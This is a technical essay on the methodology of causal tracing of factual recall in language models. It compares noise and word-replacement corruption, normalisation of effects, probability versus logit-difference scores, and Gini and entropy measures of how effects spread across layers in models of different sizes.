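Word replacement sometimes gives a sharper peak than noise does. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J two solved arithmetic problems followed by a third to complete, and corrupted the two numbers in the third. They then restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, the peak was up to four times as sharp with replacement as with noise. For multiplication, the two peaks were almost equally sharp. So one cannot estimate the replacement peak by dividing the noise peak by a constant.

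### How much noise is enough

Meng and colleagues checked whether their GPT-2 XL traces depended on the form of the noise. When they used noise with a standard deviation of σ instead of 3σ, the average total effect became very small, which made it hard to see what any restored state contributed.

Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ did enough damage for tracing, but the effects were smaller than with Gaussian noise. Some of that reduction is expected, because uniform noise over that range has a standard deviation of 3σ/√3, or about 1.7σ, which is a little over half that of the Gaussian noise.

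In another check, they corrupted both the subject and the token after it. The effects shrank somewhat, probably because the model also lost part of the relation it was supposed to complete, but the last subject token still had a strong effect. Its importance therefore does not come only from being the last corrupted token.

The most informative check used noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings, so it varied most in the directions where embeddings do. This noise also did enough damage for tracing, though the effects were smaller than at 3σ. Taken literally, the description implies that this noise has the same average variance per entry as the σ noise that did very little, but a different direction and mean. The multiple of σ therefore does not determine how strong a corruption is, even within one model. Meng and colleagues do not report total effects for any of these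 checks, so it is hard to say how much the direction matters.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than the standard level. They credit this finding to Zhang and Nanda. That paper does not report such a test, but Meng and colleagues' result with noise at σ is consistent with the warning.

Meng and colleagues set the noise to 0.025 in GPT-J and 0.03 in GPT-NeoX. They write the noise as N(0; ν) with ν = 3σ, and the second parameter in this notation is usually the variance. If 0.025 were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.158, about six times as large. But 0.025 is probably the standard deviation, because *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, describes the noise in its GPT-J traces as having a standard deviation of 3σ.

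Absolute noise levels do not transfer between models. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), a study of how irrelevant context misleads Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, reports that three standard deviations is about 0.3, which is 12 times the level for GPT-J.

Researchers also calculate σ from different sets of tokens. Meng and colleagues sampled tokens from a body of text, where common words count many times. Park and Jo used only the tokens of the subjects. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) used the whole embedding matrix, where every token in the vocabulary counts once. If rare tokens have larger or smaller embeddings than common ones, "three standard deviations" is a different amount of noise under each method, even in the same model.

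### Three standard deviations at different widths

Scaling noise to σ corrects for differences in the size of the numbers in an embedding, but not for differences in how many numbers it contains. An idealised calculation shows why the embedding's width could matter.

Suppose every entry of every embedding is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The embeddings are then isotropic, meaning they spread out equally in all directions. The same entry in two different tokens typically differs by √2 × σ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between the two tokens' embeddings is then typically √(2d) × σ, where d is the model's width.

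For noise to make one token look like another, it has to push the embedding along the line between them. Along any single line, the noise has a standard deviation of 3σ, whatever the width. Measured in these noise units, the distance between two tokens is

√(2d) × σ / 3σ = √(2d) / 3

This distance grows with the square root of the width. The last column of the table gives the noise level that would keep the distance the same as in GPT-2 Small.

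| Model | Width | Distance between two tokens at 3σ | Noise that keeps the distance at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 13 | 3.0σ |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 15 | 3.5σ |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 17 | 3.9σ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 19 | 4.3σ |
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 30 | 6.9σ |
| GPT-NeoX | 6,144 | 37 | 8.5σ |

In this idealised setting, even at a distance of 13, a decoder that picked the nearest of 50,000 embeddings would identify the wrong token only a few times in a million. The noise in each entry is three times as large as the entry itself, but the decoder combines evidence from hundreds of entries.

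Real models do much worse than this. The same level of noise reduced GPT-2 XL's average probability for the right answer by more than two thirds. The total effect may therefore depend less on how much information the noise removes than on how badly the model handles a noisy embedding. A wider model has more entries to combine, so in principle it could recover more of the subject under the same 3σ noise, but whether trained models do this has to be tested.

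Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, classify added noise as partial ablation because a noisy embedding still contains the original as one term of a sum. Full ablation replaces a value with something that does not depend on the input.

Real embeddings violate the assumptions behind the table in several ways:

- Related words tend to have similar embeddings, so a rival city is closer to "Paris" than a random token is, and less noise is enough to confuse them.
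- Embeddings spread further in some directions than in others. This alone does not change the average squared distance between tokens, which depends only on the total variance, but it brings some pairs much closer together than others.
- All embeddings may share a common offset. If a researcher calculates σ from all the entries pooled together, the offset raises σ without moving any two tokens apart.
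- The entries are not independent of one another, so doubling the width need not double the usable evidence about which token it was.

The prompt also complicates the comparison, because a subject with several tokens gives the model several noisy clues and the rest of the sentence remains clean. The table therefore shows a possible bias and its direction under simple assumptions, and its last column is not a set of recommended noise levels.

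No published study appears to vary noise level and model size together, as a test of this bias would require. The nearest work corrupts text instead of embeddings. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested five models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions. They deleted, replaced or misspelled 10% to 100% of the words in part of the prompt, or added irrelevant sentences. Accuracy fell steadily as the corruption increased, but models often still gave the right answer.

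Garg and Beck also found that a model's response is not proportional to the size of the corruption. When they moved the final token's internal state a quarter of the way from its clean value to its corrupted value, a straight-line prediction of the change in the answer's logit was close. When they moved it the whole way, the prediction failed much more badly for prompts the model got wrong than for those it got right. If noise on embeddings behaves similarly, a result at one noise level cannot be scaled to estimate the result at another. Their models come from several families, so the study does not isolate the effect of model size either.

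### Making the corruption comparable

The most direct remedy is to repeat the trace at several noise levels in every model. If a difference between models holds from, for example, 2σ to 8σ, it is unlikely to result from the choice of 3σ.

Lu and colleagues ran a limited sweep of this kind in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many alternative MLPs and sends each token to a few of them. They had selected layer 44 and one of its experts using noise of 3σ. They then kept both fixed while varying the noise, and report that the qualitative pattern held. This makes the result for that expert more credible, but they did not select the layer again at each noise level, so the test cannot show whether the peak would have moved. A comparison between models would need the whole curve at every noise level.

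A noise sweep also lets the experimenter match the damage across models. The experimenter picks a target for the relative total effect, which is the total effect divided by the clean probability, and adjusts the noise in each model until the effect reaches that target. The relative total effect was 69% in Meng and colleagues' GPT-2 XL traces. With that as the target, a model with a clean probability of 50% would need enough noise to lower the probability to about 16%.

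Matching corrects for any overall advantage a wider model has in reading noisy embeddings, even if we don't know why it has one. But two models with the same average loss can be damaged in different ways. One might lose 69% of its probability on every fact, while another loses all of its probability on 69% of the facts and none on the rest. A model may also never reach the target if it can guess the answer without the subject. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 XL seems to rely on the word "performing" to guess that a person plays the piano, and no amount of noise on the person's name would remove that clue.

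Choosing facts by how much the noise damages them creates another difference between models. Lu and colleagues kept a fact only if noise lowered the logit difference by at least 0.5 and the fact met other requirements. To collect 256 usable facts, they went through 390 for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral. A stricter filter can make the corruption look equally effective in two models but leave them with different sets of facts.

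Calibration is still needed even if each indirect effect is divided by its total effect after the experiment. When noise barely changes an answer, the total effect is close to zero and the ratio can become extreme. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how models weigh a source's credibility, used noise of three standard deviations and capped the extreme values of the normalised curves for this reason. If one model has many more such cases than another, the cap will alter its results more.

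Even when corruption does equal damage in each model, it can push activations outside their normal range. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, includes a check for this in patched activations. It measures how far each patched activation is from the average clean one, adjusting for how the entries normally vary together, and flags distances above 2. However, by this formula an ordinary activation with d entries has a distance of about √d, which is 28 at width 768 and 64 at width 4,096. The fixed threshold would therefore flag nearly every activation if applied to whole residual streams. A fairer check would compare each distance with those of clean activations in the same model.

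Token replacement avoids much of this problem because the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence. Zhang and Nanda recommend it when suitable pairs exist. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that produce mathematical formulas, avoids noise for the same reason and includes replacement among its alternatives.

The main difficulty with word replacement is finding suitable pairs of prompts. The prompts in each of Zhang and Nanda's 145 pairs have equal lengths under GPT-2's tokeniser, so the pairs can be used with GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL. Some may have unequal lengths under GPT-NeoX's tokeniser, so a comparison across model families can use only pairs that match under every tokeniser. Each model must also answer both prompts correctly. These requirements favour short, common names, which may not be typical of the facts a model can recall.

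Like noise, word replacement does not guarantee that a fact is corrupted equally in every model. The names of two landmarks may produce very similar internal states in a small model and quite different ones in a large model, so swapping them can remove more information from the large model. Researchers still have to report the total effect for each model.

Li and Janson propose an alternative that needs no pairs. They replace a component's value with a single constant, which they train to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about the subject. Training it reduces what they call spoofing, where the replacement value feeds wrong information into the rest of the model instead of only removing information.

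Spoofing can account for most of the measured damage. When Li and Janson replaced components' values with trained constants on the task with John and Mary, the median component's loss was 11.1% of its loss when set to zero, and 17.7% of its loss when given its value from a random prompt. The resulting ranking of components correlated at 0.907 with the ranking under replaced names, the closest match of the methods they tested. They also applied the method to factual recall. Using it across model sizes would require training separate constants for every model and checking that the training had worked equally well in each.

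## Correcting for a model's confidence: autoregressive and diffusion models compared

Even if corruption hides the subject equally well in two models, their indirect effects may not be comparable. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 27%, corruption can lower that probability by at most 27 percentage points, and restoring a state rarely raises it by more than the corruption lowered it. Both changes can be much larger in a model that starts at 65%.

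Restoring one state in GPT-2 XL recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points lost, or 47%. Suppose noise lowers a more confident model from 65% to 10%, and restoring its best state regains 25 of those 55 points. Its raw indirect effect is almost three times GPT-2 XL's, but the share recovered is slightly lower, at 45%. On a plot of raw effects, the second model's peak would look much stronger.

This matters for questions about scale because larger models can be more confident about the same facts. On the 145 prompt pairs Zhang and Nanda used, the right answer had an average probability of 41.1% in GPT-2 Large, 49.0% in GPT-2 XL and 50.1% in GPT-J. If corruption removed all that probability and every model regained the same share of it, the raw effect would be 19% larger in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 Large.

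### Two diffusion models and their autoregressive partners

Park and Jo used the normalised indirect effect because the total effect varied widely between their models. They wanted to know whether autoregressive and masked diffusion language models recall facts in the same place. An autoregressive model, such as GPT-2, predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model starts with masks in place of the missing tokens and fills them in over several steps. Each token can draw on the text before and after it.

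One comparison is between LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and the diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and the other is between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the diffusion model Dream-v0-Instruct-7B. The models in each pair have the same depth and similar numbers of parameters. The second pair has more in common than the first because Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

From the 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues had collected, Park and Jo kept those that each model completed correctly with a single token, so the four models had different sets. They traced each model as Meng and colleagues had traced GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject and using ten-layer windows for MLPs and attention. For the diffusion models, they placed eight masks after the prompt and read the answer's probability at the first mask, in a single pass. They normalised each fact's effect before averaging.

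All four models had two sites with strong effects. One was at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers, where most of the effect came from the MLPs. The other was at the answer position in the upper layers, where attention dominated, as in GPT-2 XL.

Three further pairs of models, ranging from about 355 million to 8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. In all six models, the early MLP effect was concentrated within the subject. It peaked at the last subject token in five of them and at the first in DiffuGPT-m, a diffusion version of GPT-2 Medium.

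### Whether confidence explains the weaker peaks

The early peaks were lower in the diffusion models. Park and Jo considered whether this was only because those models were less confident. They split each model's facts into thirds by clean probability and measured the peak at the early site in each third:

| Model | Mean clean probability | Peak, least confident third | Peak, middle third | Peak, most confident third |
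|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.71 | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.54 | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| Dream-7B | 0.45 | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because LLaDA is more confident than Qwen on average but has much lower peaks. Park and Jo also compared facts with similar clean probabilities, in bins from 0.1–0.2 up to 0.9–1.0. LLaDA's peak was between 18% and 57% of LLaMA's in every bin, and Dream's was between 41% and 72% of Qwen's.

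The published bins allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap confidence explains. LLaDA's peak averages about 24% over its own facts, compared with 74% for LLaMA. If LLaDA's facts had the same mix of confidence levels as LLaMA's, its average would rise to about 32%, so confidence accounts for about 7 of the 50 points between them. The same adjustment hardly changes the gap between Dream and Qwen. These averages may be slightly too high because the peaks in different bins may not fall at exactly the same layer.

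Matching clean probabilities still leaves gaps in the comparison. The models in a pair were not answering the same set of facts, and facts with the same clean probability can differ in difficulty. Park and Jo also did not match the corrupted probabilities, so the noise may have done different amounts of damage within a bin.

They conclude that the diffusion models spread recall across more layers and positions. That is plausible, but the matched comparison measures only the height of the peak. In a diffusion model, the tokens before the subject can also take in the subject's noise, and restoring one subject token does not remove that noise. This could lower the peak even if recall used as few layers as in an autoregressive model. Testing the claim about layers would also require comparing the shapes of the curves.

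The table also shows that dividing by the total effect does not make a trace independent of confidence. In each of the four models, the peak was highest for the most confident third of the facts. It did not rise steadily with confidence in three of the models, where the middle third had the lowest peak, but in Dream the peak was 19 points higher for the most confident third than for the least confident.

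A related pattern appears in work on circuits, which are subsets of a model's connections that should reproduce its behaviour on a task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) scored the contribution of every connection in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M on three tasks, such as choosing a singular or plural verb. On prompts with a larger total effect, the most important connections gained more than the rest, so the contributions were concentrated in fewer connections. If facts follow the same pattern, a model with larger total effects could look more localised even after normalisation.

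### When the total effect is small

Normalised effects become unstable when noise barely changes the answer's probability. If noise lowers the probability from 50% to 49% and restoring a state raises it by 2 points, the normalised effect is 200%.

Studies of circuits have run into this problem because they similarly divide how far the answer changes when only the circuit responds to the clean prompt by how far it changes in the full model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested a known GPT-2 Small circuit for the task with John and Mary, and found prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference. A single prompt at 20,000% would raise the average of 1,000 prompts by 20 percentage points.

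Wu and colleagues checked whether such scores came from bad circuits. The most extreme scores occurred where the full model's total effect was close to zero. The circuit's error before division tended to be larger on prompts with large total effects, so the extreme scores came from dividing by small total effects.

One response is to exclude unstable facts. In their matched comparison, Park and Jo left out facts with a clean probability below 0.1. This removes many small total effects but would keep the fact whose probability fell from 50% to 49%. Requiring a minimum total effect would exclude it. The code in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) replaces a denominator of exactly zero with 1, which prevents an error but leaves a denominator of 0.001 unchanged.

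Requiring a minimum clean probability, like filtering on noise damage, can leave the models with different sets of facts. It will usually remove more of a small model's facts and leave the easier ones. It is safer to drop a fact from every model if it falls below the minimum in any of them, and to report how many facts each model would have lost if filtered separately.

### Averaging the ratios or dividing the averages

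Another response is to average first and divide afterwards. If r(i) is the normalised effect for fact i, then

mean IE / mean TE = Σ TE(i) × r(i) / Σ TE(i)

Dividing the averages is therefore a weighted average of the same ratios, in which facts with large total effects count for more. A fact with a total effect near zero has almost no weight, so it can't dominate the result. The difference between the two methods is

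mean IE / mean TE − mean of r = cov(r, TE) / mean TE

where cov is the covariance, which is positive if facts with larger total effects also tend to have larger normalised effects. The two methods agree only if the covariance is zero.

Whether you average before or after dividing affects the result. Wang and colleagues, who discovered the John and Mary circuit, divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's and reported that the circuit recovered 87%. When Miller and colleagues instead calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, the result was substantially higher.

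The 47% for GPT-2 XL comes from dividing averages, while Park and Jo averaged ratios. Comparing it with LLaMA's 74% would therefore mix different methods, facts and models.

Averaging the ratios gives every fact equal weight but needs a rule for unstable cases. Dividing the averages needs no such rule, but the result mainly reflects the facts that corruption damages most. If a larger model is confident about more facts, the two models' averages may reflect different kinds of facts even when the prompts are the same.

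### Probability and logit difference

Normalisation also does not fix a distortion that comes from measuring effects in probabilities. Suppose only two answers are possible, and d is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The probability of the right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This curve is steep near d = 0 and flat far from it on either side, so the same rise in a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40.

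Two invented models illustrate how this changes a trace. Corruption moves d from 4 to −4 in model A and from 8 to −8 in the more confident model B. The table gives the normalised effect of three restored states, measured both ways.

| By logit difference, both models | By probability, model A | By probability, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 89.5% | 98.2% |

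If the peak layer regains 50% of the logit difference and its neighbour regains 25%, the peak is twice as high as its neighbour in both models. Measured in probability, it is about 5 times as high in model A and 28 times as high in model B. The more confident model, B, therefore seems far more localised, although each layer regains the same share of the logit difference in both models. When layers regain most of the logit difference, measuring in probability can instead make model B seem less localised, because a layer that regains 75% and one that regains 100% have almost the same probability.

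Heimersheim and Nanda argue that probability makes patching plots overly sharp because it exaggerates effects near a threshold and suppresses them elsewhere. In their example from GPT-2 Medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 becomes a jump in the probability of the right answer. After layer 18, the probability levels off.

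Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of score matters when localising facts in GPT-2 XL. They restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at every token of the prompt. They summed the effects across layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
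| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With word replacement, the last subject token appears more than four times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability, but almost equally important when measured by logit difference. With noise, the middle tokens matter more by logit difference. The last token also ranked higher under probability with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

The S-shaped curve may explain part of this. If restoring the last subject token usually moves the logits further, it is more likely to reach the steep part of the curve. Zhang and Nanda also normalised the logit difference but not the probability, so the two scores may weight the same facts differently. Either way, the importance of the last subject token, one of the best-known results of causal tracing, depends partly on the score.

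Measuring probability can also miss components that hurt performance. On the task with John and Mary, two attention heads in GPT-2 Small lower the right name's logit. Word replacement had already reduced that name's average probability to 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, so a harmful head had to score about −0.027 or lower. One of the two scored −0.022 and was missed, while logit difference detected both. If corruption pushes probabilities closer to zero in larger models, a trace based on probability will miss more of their harmful components.

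One argument for comparing models by probability is that probabilities always run from 0 to 1. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that absolute logit scales, by contrast, often differ between models. This is a good objection to comparing raw logit differences, but a weaker one to comparing normalised differences, which are ratios and so stay the same if every logit in a model is doubled.

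Logit difference requires a wrong answer to compare with the correct one. Noise does not provide a wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda reused the one from the replacement prompt. A comparison across model sizes has to use the same wrong answer in every model, and preferably repeat the measurement with a few others.

### Larger models that are also more confident

If confidence rises with model size, it can raise the raw indirect effect, change which facts pass a filter and sharpen the peak in a probability plot, all without any change in how the model recalls facts. When raw probability is the only score, a taller or sharper peak in a larger model is therefore weak evidence of greater localisation.

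Matching facts by clean probability, as Park and Jo did, removes much of this problem, but it can also hide part of the effect of model size. This would happen if training a larger model made it more confident because a few layers contributed much more to the answer. Comparing the models on all shared facts shows how they differ overall, and comparing them on the matched facts shows whether they still differ at the same confidence.

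Using both scores adds little work because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, calculating another score takes little computation compared with running the model. If a peak sharpens with model size in probability but not in normalised logit difference, the likely cause is the S-shaped curve. If it sharpens in both, even among facts of equal confidence, a difference in how the models recall facts becomes a more credible explanation.

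## How unevenly effects are spread across layers in seventeen models

Park and Jo concluded that diffusion models spread recall over more layers, but they measured the height of the peak. Measuring spread requires a number that describes the whole curve. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) calculated the Gini coefficient of the layer effects in seventeen models. This coefficient is 0 when every layer has the same effect and close to 1 when a single layer accounts for all of it.

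### Seventeen models and one hundred facts each

The seventeen models are five GPT models (four sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-J), three LLaMA models, five Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further to imitate its reasoning model R1, so they add no new architecture. The seventeen range from 124 million to 14 billion parameters and from 12 to 48 layers.

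Choe and colleagues used 100 CounterFact prompts that a model had completed correctly, and they do not state whether every model got the same 100. They ran causal traces with noise of three standard deviations and focused on the last subject token. If x(l) is the average effect at layer l and L is the number of layers, then

Gini = Σ Σ |x(i) − x(j)| / (2L × Σ x(l))

where the double sum runs over every ordered pair of layers.

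In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the early MLP layers had high effects, and the effects of attention and MLPs were fairly even across layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the Qwen-based DeepSeek model of the same size, the early attention layers had high effects too, and the attention effects were concentrated in a few layers. The larger Qwen models showed the same concentration.

GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large were exceptions among the GPT models, with effects spread less evenly across layers. From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, the spread is uneven, even, uneven, and even. It therefore shows no steady trend with size across these four models, which are the cleanest test of scale in the study because they differ mainly in size.

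How large any of these differences are is harder to say. Choe and colleagues give the Gini coefficients only as the heights of bars in two figures. The numbers printed above the bars are layer numbers, counted from 0, and mark the layer where the effect is most concentrated. For attention in the Qwen models they are:

| Model | Layers | Marked attention layer | Relative depth (l / L) |
|---|---|---|---|
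| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 2 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 5 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 5 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 10% |

The marked layer is layer 5 in all three of the largest models, although their depths range from 28 to 48 layers. If this pattern is reliable, early attention in Qwen may follow the layer number more closely than relative depth. However, the labels have no error bars, and they differ between studies. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest single state is labelled at layer 13 and the strongest MLP at layer 15, each two layers earlier than in Meng and colleagues' traces of the same model.

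The Gini coefficient doesn't show which layers have the largest effects. Shuffling the layers leaves it unchanged, so six adjacent active layers give the same value as six scattered ones. It also ignores the size of the effects, so a model whose attention layers have effects of 10, 0, 0 and 0 points gets the same value as one with effects of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Choe and colleagues describe the DeepSeek family as concentrated in attention without making an exception for the model built on LLaMA, but they report no clear attention contribution at the last subject token in that model. Both statements can be true if the model's attention effects are tiny but uneven.

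### Entropy, the effective number of layers and Gini

The main alternative to Gini is entropy, which several measures of concentration share as a starting point. To calculate it, divide each layer's effect by the sum of all the effects, so that the results p(l) add up to 1. Then

H = −Σ p(l) × log p(l)

With natural logarithms, H is 0 if one layer has the whole effect and log L if all L layers have equal effects. Three further measures come from it:

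- H / log L, the normalised entropy, runs from 0 to 1 at any depth.
- exp(H), the effective number of layers, is the number of equally important layers that would give the same entropy.
- exp(H) / L is the effective number as a share of the model's depth.

The small invented model from the first section has four layers, with effects of 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. Their terms in the entropy are 0.230, 0.306, 0.322 and 0.230, so H is 1.09 and exp(H) is 2.97. The effects are therefore spread about as widely as they would be across three equal layers. For the Gini coefficient, the six differences between pairs of layers add up to 1.6. Counting each pair in both orders doubles this to 3.2, and dividing by 2 × 4 gives a coefficient of 0.40.

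Here are all the measures for that model and for the ten-layer model it was compared with:

| Measure | Small model, 4 layers | Large model, 10 layers | More localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.09 | 1.73 | Small |
| exp(H) | 2.97 | 5.63 | Small |
| H / log L | 0.79 | 0.75 | Large |
| exp(H) / L | 0.74 | 0.56 | Large |
| Gini | 0.40 | 0.56 | Large |

The large model spreads its effect over more layers but a smaller fraction of its depth. Reporting only the Gini coefficient or only the effective number leaves out half of this result.

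### Numbers of layers and shares of depth

Gini depends on the number of layers, L. If k layers have equal effects and the rest have none, Gini is 1 − k/L, while the effective number is exactly k.

| Active layers | exp(H) | exp(H) / L | Gini | H / log L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 24 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 12 of 48 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 6 of 48 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.46 |

If the claim is about how many layers take part, for instance because someone wants to edit or monitor all of them, exp(H) is the measure to use. It gives 6 for both models with six active layers, whatever their depth. If the claim is that recall takes up a smaller part of a larger model, exp(H) / L and Gini are suitable, because they treat 6 active layers of 24 and 12 of 48 as equally localised.

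Normalised entropy is unsuitable for comparing either the number or the share of active layers across models of different depths. When depth increases from 24 to 48 layers, the score rises from 0.56 to 0.64 if a quarter of the layers remain active, and falls from 0.56 to 0.46 if six remain active. A 48-layer model would need about 8.9 effective layers to score 0.56, which is neither the same number nor the same share as in the 24-layer model. Researchers usually divide by log L to make models of different depths comparable. This gives the models the same minimum and maximum, but equal scores between those limits do not mean that the number or share of active layers is equal.

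Because Gini measures shares, some of the difference between models in Choe and colleagues' results could come from depth alone. If recall used four equally important layers in every model, Gini would be 0.75 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, 0.86 in a 28-layer Qwen model and 0.92 in GPT-2 XL. Depth could therefore help explain why LLaMA-3.2-1B looks more even than Qwen, but not why GPT-2 XL, the deepest of the three, also looks even.

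The restoration window could add to the bias. Choe and colleagues built on Meng and colleagues' code and do not state which window they used. If they kept that code's ten-layer window, one active layer in the middle of the model would look like ten, giving a Gini of 0.79 in GPT-2 XL but only 0.38 in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

Rules of thumb for interpreting Gini values have the same problem. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) applies Gini to the effects of patching different parts of GPT-2 Small's internal state. It treats values above 0.6 as good because, in its examples with such values, one part had a much larger effect than all the others. Over 48 layers, a value of 0.6 can also mean that 19 layers have equal effects and the other 29 have none.

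The same paper shows that the Gini coefficient depends on the size of the units. In one example, dividing each part's effect by its number of dimensions lowered the coefficient from 0.46 to 0.22, so much of the apparent concentration had come from some parts being bigger. Layers in one transformer usually have equal widths, but restoration windows cut short at the ends of a model are still unequal units.

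### Negative effects

None of these measures works directly on a trace in which restoring some layers makes the answer worse. A negative share has no logarithm, so entropy is undefined. The Gini formula still gives a number, but it may lie outside the measure's normal range. For example, layer effects of 6, 2, −2 and 0 points give 1.08.

Researchers deal with this in several ways. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) cuts off each normalised effect at 0 and 1 before ranking layers. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, use absolute values. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), which measures how widely a computation is distributed among neurons, squares each contribution before calculating entropy. For the four effects above, the three choices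 give:

| Treatment | Values used | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative effects to zero | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| Take absolute values | 6, 2, 2, 0 | 2.6 | 0.45 |
| Square every effect | 36, 4, 4, 0 | 1.8 | 0.61 |

Setting negative effects to zero is suited to finding which layers help restore the answer, while taking absolute values is suited to finding which layers influence it at all. Squaring can also be used to find layers with any influence, but it exaggerates large effects even if none are negative, so its results are not comparable with those of the other two methods.

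The choice between taking absolute values of negative effects and setting them to zero matters more when negative effects become more common as models get larger. This happened at tokens before the last subject token in the traces by Meng and colleagues. Including those tokens would make effects in the largest models look more spread out across layers if the analysis used absolute values, but not if it set negative effects to zero.

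Choe and colleagues say only that they normalised the effects and aggregated them by layer. Dividing every effect by the same number, such as the average total effect, would not change the Gini. Another common normalisation subtracts the smallest effect and then rescales, so that the lowest layer is at 0 and the highest at 1. This removes negative values but can change the Gini considerably. Effects of 6, 5, 5 and 4 have a Gini of 0.08, but subtracting 4 from each gives 2, 1, 1 and 0, which have a Gini of 0.38. Publishing the layer effects would let readers check which normalisation a result depends on.

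### A small effect in every layer

Small positive effects in every layer cause a different problem. Suppose one layer has half of the total effect and the other half is spread equally over the remaining layers. The effective number of layers is then 2 × √(L − 1), which increases with depth even though the dominant layer's share stays the same.

| Measure | 24 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the strongest layer | 50% | 50% |
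| exp(H) | 9.6 | 13.7 |
| exp(H) / L | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| H / log L | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Gini | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The deeper model looks clearly less localised by effective number but clearly more localised by effective share. Gini barely differs between the two models. This fits *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), which applies entropy and Gini to how a model divides its work among experts. The paper describes entropy as responding most to how many units are in use, and Gini as responding more to the gaps between them.

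A background floor can also distort Gini. In the table, the background adds up to half of the effect at both depths, so each layer's part of it shrinks as the model gets deeper. The background might instead be the same size in every layer. If the strongest layer has an effect of 10 points and each of the others has 0.5, the effective number rises from 10.7 at 24 layers to 27.4 at 48, and Gini falls from 0.42 to 0.28. The deeper model would look much less localised by either measure, only because it has more layers with a trivial effect.

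Such floors occur in practice. Li and Janson traced attention at the subject tokens, restoring nine layers at a time. With Gaussian noise, the effects were slightly positive from layer 0 to layer 30. When they replaced the subject with trained constants, the effects were highly positive in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. If the layers in each set were weighted equally, the effects would be spread across 31 layers under noise and 12 under the constants, in the same model.

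A floor can also come from random error. Suppose a layer has no real effect, but its measured average has a standard error of 1 point. Setting negative results to zero produces an average effect of 0.4 points, and taking absolute values produces 0.8. Setting negatives to zero therefore adds almost 19 points of spurious effect over 47 inactive layers, compared with 9 points over 23. Using more facts reduces this bias only if the experimenter averages over facts before removing the negative values.

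One way to reduce the problem is to measure the floor, for example with the control runs that patch unrelated states, and subtract it. Another is to report a measure that gives small effects less weight, such as the participation ratio, (Σ x)² / Σ x². *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) uses this ratio to count how many internal features affect a model's output. Applied to layers, it also equals k when k layers have equal effects and the rest have none, but it barely changes with depth in the table's example, from 3.8 at 24 layers to 3.9 at 48. It does less well against a floor of constant height, rising from 4.4 to 10.0 in the example with 10 and 0.5 points, so controls are still needed.

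### Models of equal depth

Comparing models with the same number of layers removes most of these difficulties. At a fixed depth, H, H / log L, exp(H) and exp(H) / L rank models in the same order, because the last three all increase with H. Only Gini can give a different order.

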